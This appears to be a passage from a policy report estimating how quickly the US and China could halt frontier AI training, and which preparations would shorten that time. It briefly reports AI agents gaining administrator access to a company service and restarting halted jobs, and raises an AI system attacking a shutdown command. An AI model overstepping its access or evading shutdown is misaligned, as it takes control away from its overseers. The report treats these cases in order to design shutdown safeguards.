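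| US deepwater drilling: rig explosion, April 20, 2010 | 37 days | 38 days | About 6–9 weeks | A few rigs went abroad | Ban lifted after 4.5 months, first new permit after 9 |

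## A worked estimate of the time to a worldwide halt

No one appears to have published an estimate of the full time from an alarming event to a worldwide halt in frontier training. The estimate below is original to this report and adds up the times already given for each stage. Many of those times are rough guesses, so the totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

The calculation covers three cases:

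- Voluntary halt: the five leading American developers agree to stop, with no government order and no Chinese involvement.
- Unprepared order: the United States and China both order a halt, having done nothing to prepare for one.
- Prepared order: the same two governments order a halt after agreeing on a trigger, passing the necessary laws, registering chips and installing monitoring equipment.

All three assume that the event alarms the people who have to decide. Without shared alarm, the two governments might take one to five years to agree, and the other stages would add little to the total time.

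The calculation also assumes that the five American developers do 92 percent of frontier training, Chinese developers do 7.5 percent, and everyone else, including hidden projects, does 0.5 percent. These shares are guesses based on where the chips are and who uses them.

### The times for each stage

The times are in days, and 0 means a few hours. Execution starts when the companies agree to stop or when the order takes effect.

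For a voluntary halt:

| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 4 | 12 | Victims may notice an attack within days, but OpenAI took 11.5 days in July |
| Decision | 7 | 14 | 28 | The companies first need an assurance that the government won't prosecute them |
| Legal order | 0 | 0 | 0 | None needed |
| Execution, to 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | Engineers can end the largest runs within an hour |
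| Execution, to 90% | 4 | 7 | 12 | The companies have to find almost all their smaller jobs too |

The five companies run 92 percent of frontier training, so they have to stop 98 percent of their own (90 ÷ 92) to stop 90 percent of the world's. This is why the last step takes a week rather than a day.

For an unprepared order:

| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 4 | 12 | As above |
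| Decision | 10 | 60 | 120 | Leaders could announce parallel halts quickly or argue over inspections and export controls |
| Legal order | 1 | 3 | 14 | An order under the Defense Production Act takes 1–3 days and a new law up to 14 |
| Execution, to 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | As above |
| Execution, to 90% | 1 | 2 | 7 | Willing companies need about a day, but cutting off an unwilling one takes longer |
| Execution, to 99% | 14 | 30 | 270 | Authorities have to search for hidden clusters, down to 1,000 chips in the high estimate |
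| Verification | 14 | 35 | 56 | Inspectors visit the known sites after the owners switch them off |

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to plans in which an alarmed president quickly compels the developers to obey. The companies are private, and Congress and the courts have powers of their own. The high estimate of 14 days for the legal order allows time for Congress to pass a new law, but doesn't account for the possibility that Congress refuses.

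For a prepared order:

| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 | 1 | 4 | Companies have to report incidents at once, and the governments have a hotline |
| Decision | 1 | 7 | 30 | Leaders only have to agree that the event meets the trigger |
| Legal order | 0 | 1 | 3 | The laws and draft orders exist |
| Execution, to 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | As above |
| Execution, to 90% | 1 | 1 | 3 | Companies have rehearsed the shutdown |
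| Execution, to 99% | 7 | 14 | 42 | Most chips are on a register, but companies still have to find forgotten jobs |
| Verification | 3 | 7 | 28 | Inspectors and monitoring equipment are already in place |

The verification times for a prepared order depend on equipment that exists only as prototypes. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that two groups have built prototype network taps. MIRI's own experiments suggest that bandwidth limits affect training and inference differently enough to tell them apart.

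### The totals

For an unprepared order, the middle time to stop 90 percent of frontier training is:

4 (detection) + 60 (decision) + 3 (legal order) + 2 (execution) = 69 days

The table gives the middle total in days for each case, with the sums of the low and high times in parentheses.

| Case | 50% stopped | 90% stopped | 99% stopped | Verified halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary halt | 18 (8–41) | 25 (12–52) | Never | Only if the companies admit foreign inspectors |
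| Unprepared order | 67 (12–147) | 69 (13–153) | 97 (26–416) | 102 (26–202) |
| Prepared order | 9 (1–38) | 10 (2–40) | 23 (8–79) | 16 (4–65) |

The times for a verified halt cover only known sites, not hidden chips. With preparation, a verified halt can therefore come before 99 percent of training has stopped.

The ranges are too wide, because the stages are unlikely to all be at their fastest or all at their slowest. If the stages varied independently, a common rule of thumb would be to square each stage's distance from its middle value, add the squares and take the square root. For 90 percent under an unprepared order, that would narrow the range from 13–153 days to about 19–131 days. But the stages are not fully independent. For example, if the event is hard to understand, both detection and the decision will take longer.

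A voluntary halt stops most training about six weeks sooner than an unprepared order, because the companies don't wait for the Chinese government. But it can't stop 99 percent of training while Chinese developers continue.

Even a prepared order might not halt 99 percent of frontier training. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement, would track 98.5 percent of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), an unsigned summary. At the end of 2025, the untracked 1.5 percent would have been about 240,000 of the 16 million H100-equivalents in use. If only an eighth of those 240,000 were doing frontier training, they would make up 1 percent of the world total for such training.

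### Which stages overlap

If no order has been prepared, the decision takes 60 of the 69 days. Lawyers can draft the order during that time, which might save a day or two. Authorities could also start searching for hidden chips early, because they don't need an order to read sales records and satellite images. If they finished searching before the order came, the only work left would be for companies to find their forgotten jobs, and the time to 99 percent would fall from 97 days to about 81.

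Verification and execution both start when the order is given, so only the longer of the two adds to the time needed for a verified halt. But if China waited for inspectors to confirm the American halt, it would give its own order on about day 102 instead of day 67.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table sets one stage at a time to its low and high values and keeps the other stages at their middle values for an unprepared order.

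| Stage changed | Days to 90% | Days to 99% | Days to a verified halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 97 | 102 |
| Detection (1 or 12 days) | 66–77 | 94–105 | 99–110 |
| Decision (10 or 120 days) | 19–129 | 47–157 | 52–162 |
| Legal order (1 or 14 days) | 67–80 | 95–108 | 100–113 |
| Execution to 90% (1 or 7 days) | 68–74 | No change | No change |
| Execution to 99% (14 or 270 days) | No change | 81–337 | No change |
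| Verification (14 or 56 days) | No change | No change | 81–123 |

How soon 90 percent of training stops depends most on how long the governments take to decide, while how soon 99 percent stops depends most on the search for hidden chips. Stopping 90 percent would take 16 days if the governments could decide in a week but prepared nothing else, and 63 days if they prepared everything else but still took 60 days to decide. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the other preparations, because better verification would probably speed up the decision too.

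A small change in some assumptions could change the results a lot. If the American share of frontier training were 89 percent instead of 92, a voluntary halt could never stop 90 percent of that training. A court could also undo part of an ordered halt. OpenAI's share in this calculation is about 26 percent, so if it alone won an injunction and restarted all its training, the stopped share would fall to about 73 percent.

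The largest uncertainty about verification is whether inference has to stop. If an unprepared halt left finished models running, verification would need equipment that takes one to two years to prepare, so the total would be 14 to 26 months instead of 102 days.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't need this equipment. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Most of these companies already record much of what their employees do, so giving inspectors access could be fairly simple.

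If such inspectors needed up to six weeks to learn a company's systems, two unprepared governments could verify a halt in about 109 days without switching off inference. But each country would show its rival some of its most valuable secrets. AI Frontiers replies that spies can already steal most of them. Even if that is true, leaders would probably take longer to agree to these inspections, which would offset some of the time saved on verification.

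### Comparison with past shutdowns

The estimate of 69 days (about 10 weeks) for an unprepared order is similar to the time it took to halt American car production (8–9 weeks), deepwater drilling (6–9 weeks) and Chinese cryptocurrency mining (about 12 weeks, if the halt ever reached 90 percent). Only one government had to decide in each of those cases, so 69 days is probably optimistic for two rival governments.

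The estimate of 10 days for a prepared order is longer than the roughly four days regulators took to ground the Boeing 737 MAX using powers they already had. None of the past shutdowns resembles a voluntary halt among competitors. The nearest attempt, the 2023 open letter, did not lead any developer to halt training.

The estimate also shares the main bias of the historical cases, because it assumes that leaders do eventually agree.

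### Other published estimates

The closest published estimates cover only the negotiations. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and charts*, a forecasting post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how long the United States and China would need to negotiate an AI safety agreement after their policy elites became aware of the risk. Its initial estimate is one to two years, but it adopts a forecast of about four years from Oliver Guest, a researcher who studied the question in more depth.

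With those times for the decision, an unprepared order would take between one and four years to stop 90 percent of training. The post's times are longer than the 60 days used here mostly because the post is about a negotiated agreement, in which leaders would have more to settle. The 60 days are for parallel orders issued after a severe shock, with most of the details left for later. The longer times are more suitable if leaders would not stop training until they had a full agreement.

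The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require pacing with little setup time. That view concerns what happens after the government has decided, so it is compatible with the estimate, in which the legal order and execution take only five of the 69 days.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, warns instead that its preferred pacing strategy will be impossible without preparation now. That strategy would move resources away from only the riskiest research, so officials would have to distinguish that research from the rest. A complete pause would not require this distinction, so it is easier to order at short notice.

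### How far China is behind

The size of the US lead in AI partly determines how much earlier than China the United States could safely stop. Epoch AI measures this lead with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's AI testing center similarly estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

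Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, made the lead look much smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the supposed lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

That was probably an exaggeration. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to a think tank report, gives Kimi K3 a score of 158 on Epoch's index, against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models in 2026 were on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones, which implies progress of about 2 points a month. At that rate, Kimi K3's 5-point gap put it about two and a half months behind. Its hacking skills lagged further. *UK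 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for a 2.7 percent difference, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent in October. These percentages are hard to convert into time, because a few percent on a benchmark could represent weeks or many months of work.

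The gap may now be widening again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers abroad. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

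### How long one country could stop before the other

If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would lose a source of help and a target to catch up with. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 documents that found Chinese organizations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train their models on American models' output. For this reason, the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, although it puts the American lead at only four to eight months.

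Those figures imply that Chinese developers on their own would advance between one-third and two-thirds as fast as American developers do now:

catch-up time = American lead ÷ relative speed of Chinese progress

| American lead | Catch-up time at two-thirds speed | Catch-up time at one-third speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 2.5 months | 3.75 months | 7.5 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
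| 8 months | 12 months | 24 months |

If the American companies stop voluntarily while the two governments are still negotiating, the United States will stop training before China does. With the middle value for every stage, the companies agree to stop on day 18 and both governments issue their orders on day 67, a gap of seven weeks. With the high values, the gap would be about three and a half months.

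A lead of two and a half months would therefore be just enough even at the high values, but it would leave almost no time to verify the Chinese halt. A lead of four months would leave more time for verification. With a lead of two weeks, China would catch up before it had to stop.

Stopping first is also less risky than it sounds, because American developers could restart from their checkpoints. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. *Stop AI now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a pause by one country would therefore end, probably within months or at best a few years. That is long enough to negotiate a joint halt if something has alarmed both countries, but perhaps not otherwise.

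Catching up may be the wrong standard if the greatest danger lies well beyond today's models. *AI breakout time*, another LessWrong post, proposes basing limits on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to go from the permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones. A seven-week gap between the American and Chinese halts would be tolerable if that took two years, even if China caught up. But if it took only three months, waiting 69 days for both countries to stop could itself be too dangerous.

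## Preparations that would shorten the time

Preparation would cut the estimated time to stop 90 percent of frontier training from 69 days to 10. Of the 59 days saved, 53 come from a faster decision, 3 from faster detection, and 3 from faster legal orders and shutdowns.

The table divides these savings among the preparations, largest first. The division is a rough guess because several preparations would speed up the same decision.

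| Preparation | Days saved in stopping 90% | Other time saved | Cost | Time to put in place | Useful without a deal with China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and terms agreed with China | 35 | None | Political concessions | 1–5 years | No |
| Named decision-makers and hotlines | 11 | None | Very low | Weeks | Yes |
| Verification equipment and inspectors | 10 | 28 days in confirming the halt | $1.5–15 billion for the five largest sites | 1–2 years | A little |
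| Drafted orders and clear legal authority | 2 | Weeks, if they prevent an injunction | Lawyers' time and a risk of abuse | Weeks for drafts, a year or more for a law | Yes |
| Shutdown drills | 1 | A few days in finding forgotten jobs | About $8 million per drill at a large company | Weeks | Yes |
| Chip registry | 0 | 16 days in reaching 99%, or months if many chips are missing | Low | 6–12 months | Yes |
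| Embedded auditors | 0 | Up to 6 weeks in confirming that American companies have stopped | About $50 million a year | 1–3 months | Yes |
| Antitrust clearance | 0 | About 10 days in a voluntary halt | Lawyers' time | 3 months or more | Yes |
| Suspension clauses in cloud contracts | 0 | Days of argument with a provider | Very low | Next contract renewal | Yes |
| Staged power-down plans | 0 | Hours | Low | Months | Yes |

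The estimated cost of verification equipment is 1 to 10 percent of the price of the chips, based on a price of $30,000 per H100-equivalent. That price probably overstates the equipment cost, since newer chips give more computing for the money. The estimated cost of auditors is based on 100 people at $500,000 each.

An agreement with China would save the most time, but it would take the longest to reach and is the least likely to succeed. A government can make most of the other preparations alone and could finish several within weeks.

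Verification equipment would rank higher if finished models had to stay on, because the table assumes that an unprepared halt switches them off.

### Orders and the people who sign them

A drafted order saves only about two days, but it could keep a halt from collapsing in court, as the poorly explained drilling moratorium of 2010 did. Lawyers could write most of the reasons for a halt in advance and add the facts of the emergency later. They would also need to settle:

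- which training has to stop, with limits on chips as well as on named models
- whether companies may use the chips for customers or safety tests in the meantime
- where the checkpoints stay and who may copy them
- when the order expires, and what a company has to show before it resumes.

Only Congress can provide clear legal authority, so officials should draft orders under existing statutes first.

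The people who receive a warning also have to know who can act on it. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations on preparing for AI that automates AI research. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center, to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place staff inside the leading companies. IFP proposes 184 employees and at least $84 million a year, though naming an official and two deputies would cost almost nothing.

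IFP also recommends that CAISI write guidelines for the "day after" a sudden jump in AI capabilities. These would set risk thresholds and specify what companies should do when they reach one. IFP does not think governments should apply such guidelines now, and it expects the planning to be more useful than the document. The thresholds would be the most useful part for a halt because they could speed up a decision, as OpenAI's own threshold did with Astra.

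### Drills, contracts and power plans

A shutdown drill should stop real jobs, because a rehearsal on paper would not reveal forgotten copies of a run or agents that restart it. A company could cancel all its training jobs for four hours, time the shutdown, and have a separate team look for anything still running. If OpenAI did this with the roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents it may have used for research at the end of 2025, the cost in chip time would be:

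870,000 chips × 4 hours × $2.20 = about $7.7 million

A first drill on a single cluster would cost far less and would probably expose many of the same mistakes.

Cloud contracts could require the provider to stop a customer's training as soon as it receives a binding government order. The provider would keep the customer's data, prevent copies from being moved elsewhere and leave inference running. Developers would probably accept such a clause more readily if it excluded informal requests from officials and promised to restore service when the order ended.

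Staged power-down plans mostly prevent damage to the grid. IFP wants Congress to speed up grid connections for large users that agree to cut their consumption when the grid is short of power, which could help get such plans written. In June 2026, federal regulators ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for such users. But a data center can honor such an agreement by switching to its own generators, so a plan for a halt would have to specify which computing stops as well as how much grid power the site gives up.

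### Registries and auditors

A chip registry is one of the few preparations that get harder with delay. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, because few factories make them. IFP proposes that chipmakers keep records of their customers and that the Commerce Department's export bureau combine these records into a registry.

Barnett would go further and limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, having them rent computing from large cloud companies instead. This would keep the chips in fewer places. It would also give the biggest cloud companies even more of the market, so it would meet much more resistance than a registry.

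The AI Futures Project recommends choosing and vetting individual auditors in advance and agreeing on what they may see. Auditors who already know a company's systems when a halt begins can start checking computing jobs that day.

### Getting the verification equipment ready

Verification first needs people and hardware, and only later factories. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology. One rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million, and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP therefore proposes that CAISI and industry jointly lead a consortium to obtain chips from AI companies and lend them to researchers.

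The consortium would also run a contest in which each team gets a small cluster using less than a megawatt, and the teams make mock agreements about how to use their clusters. A team could win a prize by breaking an agreement without getting caught or by proving that another team had broken one. The contest would be valuable because most estimates of how well the equipment resists cheating are still theoretical. Barnett warns that the equipment will have to withstand attacks by governments, which have far more resources than a contest team.

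After the contest, the consortium would build a complete data center that outsiders could verify. IFP also proposes that American intelligence agencies track where other countries keep their chips and how they use them, in case governments want an agreement before the equipment is ready.

### Talks with China

IFP wants the United States to use its AI talks with China to develop common guidelines for managing rapid capability gains. The two sides would also discuss which verification technology to use, and whether to inspect each other or rely on a third party. Barnett suggests they exchange the locations of major data centers and updates on their models' abilities. These steps should be easier to begin because none of them requires either side to promise a halt.

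The same two programs also favor keeping China short of chips and chipmaking equipment. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing as China and a lead of about eight months. It thinks tighter controls and other measures could, in the best case, extend the lead to more than two years. The United States would then have more room to stop earlier and wait longer for China. But a halt that froze a two-year lead would be a much worse deal for China, so the controls could prolong negotiations and offset some of the time saved by the talks.

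### What a compute disclosure would show

A company that knows what every chip is doing can stop training faster and prove it more easily. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their computing. They work at the AI Futures Project, and their scheme has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the hours and the kind of work.
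2. AI systems and staff classify each job by whether it helps make models more capable. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much of its computing is idle.
3. The company publishes the share of computing that went to each kind of work.
4. An independent auditor verifies the figures.

In one example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing for capabilities research, 19 percent to serve customers and 4 percent for research that does little to advance capabilities, such as some safety work. Another 4 percent goes to checking for misuse, and 7 percent is idle. Capabilities research is much broader than frontier training, since it includes training, experiments, data generation and the AI agents that help with all of these.

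The auditor's hardest task would be to find jobs missing from the log. The auditor could compare the number of chips the log covers with the number the company owns or rents. If a company had 1 million H100-equivalents and its log covered 950,000, the auditor would know to look for the other 50,000.

Classification is more open to dispute, because an agent that fixes bugs in a customer product might also improve the software that trains the next model. Larsen and Dean would count work as capabilities research if it advances capabilities at all, even when it also helps safety. This would close a loophole, but companies might then run fewer safety experiments to stay under a limit. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, identify both dangers in existing rules and call for accounting standards that are hard to game and don't discourage work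 to reduce risks.

The log would help with a halt even if the company never published the totals, because engineers could use it to find forgotten jobs. Those jobs account for much of the 14 days that even a prepared halt takes to get from the order to 99 percent.

### What a 15 percent cap would do

Once the disclosures exist, companies or governments could cap the share of computing that goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better and better successors, by about a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over, so governments should spend the year preparing a more lasting agreement.

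In their example, the cap would cut the share of the company's computing used for capabilities research from 64 to 15 percent. But if the company's total computing grew 3.3 times a year, after about 15 months that 15 percent would be as much computing as the original 64 percent. The cap would have to keep falling to hold research at the reduced level.

A 15 percent cap would also leave room for frontier training. At the end of 2025, it would have allowed OpenAI about 260,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what a cutting-edge run uses. The cap would speed up a halt mainly because the company would already have logs, auditors and practice in moving chips to other work. Officials could then order a halt by lowering a limit that everyone knew how to measure.

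The AI Futures Project suggests trying smaller measures first. Its August proposals include a pilot in which companies devote 5 to 20 percent of their computing to safety research and publish the results. Publication would discourage companies from disguising capabilities work as safety research, because rivals would benefit from the published work. The pilot would give auditors practice in checking how companies use their chips, though it would do little to prepare engineers to stop training runs.

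### How the published programs differ

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), an earlier MIRI paper, is the closest to a full inventory of what a halt would need. It rated the technological readiness of 35 measures. Fifteen, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and protecting whistleblowers, faced no technological hurdles. Twelve needed significant effort, and eight, including location tracking built into chips, lacked even working prototypes.

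The 2025 list gives no costs or timetable, but Barnett's 2026 paper provides a good way to set priorities, based on which losses governments could later reverse. A country that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year. But it would be hard to recover chips that have spread to thousands of owners, and almost impossible to undo a published research advance or prove that a developer had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. By that standard, tracking chips and monitoring capabilities are more urgent than a ranking by days saved would suggest.

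| Program | Aim | Main contribution | Main gap for a fast halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues, July 2025 | Make a halt technically possible | A list of measures rated by readiness | No costs or timetable |
| Barnett, August 2026 | Keep the option of a halt open | Shows which losses are hard to reverse | Little on the first days of a halt |
| IFP, August 2026 | Manage automated AI research without slowing it now | Assigns tasks to particular agencies | Prefers moving resources to stopping work |
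| AI Futures Project, August and November 2026 | Slow the frontier, starting in the United States | Pilots and compute disclosures | Little on legal authority |

The four programs differ on how much AI development to restrain, but all favor better information about AI companies and investment in verification. They put much less emphasis on drafted orders, shutdown drills and cloud contracts, which a government could have in place long before new chip technology is ready.

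### What already exists

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text calls for four layers of control:

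1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company responds.

None of the four layers provides for stopping training. A board committee could judge a problem serious enough for a pause, but the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority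 receives the reports or can impose sanctions.

Mascellino adds that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These standards could require each company to show, in a drill watched by its outside auditor, that it can stop all its frontier training within a day. This would be the easiest way to use the accord to prepare for a halt, and it would not need a new law.

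An executive order of June 2 also lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their public release, as Newsday (2026) reported. Participation is voluntary, and the review comes after most of the training is done. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained in September that the administration had not published the framework for these reviews.

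*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want developers to agree on limits to AI capabilities and require safeguards before each increase in capabilities. Companies have not yet agreed on any such limits, but if they did, each limit would be a predefined trigger for a pause.

### Objections to a standing shutdown power

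A president could use the power to stop training to punish a company that had criticized the government or to help a favored rival. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the measures they list would greatly expand government authority over AI, but they argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require far more intrusive measures.

That reply is reasonable if dangerous models are coming, but it doesn't prevent abuse in the meantime. The AI Futures Project's more practical answer is to limit computing by the same percentage at every company. To favor one company, officials would then have to ignore a visible violation, whereas they could more easily hide a bias if they judged each company's risk. The same limit could still affect some companies more than others. If companies could use their chips only for customers, one with few customers would have to leave most of its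 chips idle.

The government already has some of this power in a less accountable form. It used a letter that no other agency had reviewed to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. A law could be safer than such letters if it required public reasons and quick court review, and ended any halt after perhaps 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it.

Someone could also attack the shutdown mechanism itself. If a single command could stop every AI data center, a foreign government, a criminal or an AI system might try to send or block it. Most of the preparations in the ranking avoid this problem because they rely on people at each company to check that an order is real. Chips that stop working unless they can prove their location are riskier, since an attack on the servers that check their location could disable honest owners' chips. Such chips would need a grace period and a backup way to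 confirm their location.

In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's internal services. A company should therefore keep its emergency controls on a separate system that its AI agents can't reach, and test those controls in every drill.

Inspectors and auditors could leak valuable secrets, and a list of data centers would help an enemy choose targets. Publishing only totals reduces the risk of disclosures revealing secrets. IFP also describes AI inspectors that would answer a narrow question, such as whether a company had broken an agreement, and then forget what they had read. It proposes storing especially sensitive models in a secure government data center, which could also hold checkpoints during a halt. IFP cites an estimate of $37–50 million for a small facility and $277–345 million for a large one. These measures would not fully protect the secrets,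 but companies already struggle to protect their models from foreign governments. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing capabilities while improving security could even increase the American lead, because China would have less to steal.

A pause could backfire if companies raced ahead afterwards with the chips and training data they had accumulated. The AI Futures Project considers this risk smaller for a domestic pause, which would probably be short, than for an international one that could last for years. Governments could reduce the risk by lifting the halt in stages, slowly raising a cap on research computing.

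The preparations could also set off a rush if companies expected a halt soon. To limit this, officials can avoid announcing a date in advance and base any limits on how many chips a company used before the announcement. IFP also argues for preparing early, warning that a frightened public may demand hasty measures, such as broad bans on new data centers, if the government has no better plan. Such a ban would not stop training on existing chips.

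### What to do first

In the first month:

- Draft the halt orders and the evidence that courts would want to see.
- Name the officials and company executives who can order a stop, with deputies.
- Run a shutdown drill on one cluster at each leading company, with an outside auditor watching.

In the first year:

- Pass a law that clearly covers training, with an expiry date and court review.
- Get antitrust clearance for a joint pause.
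- Start a chip registry and audited compute disclosures.
- Add suspension clauses to cloud contracts and agree on power-down plans for the largest sites.
- Open talks with China on triggers and inspections, and begin building a verifiable data center.

Later:

- Install verification equipment at the largest American and Chinese sites.
- Require secure location checks in new chips.
- Agree with China on what would trigger a halt and how it would end.
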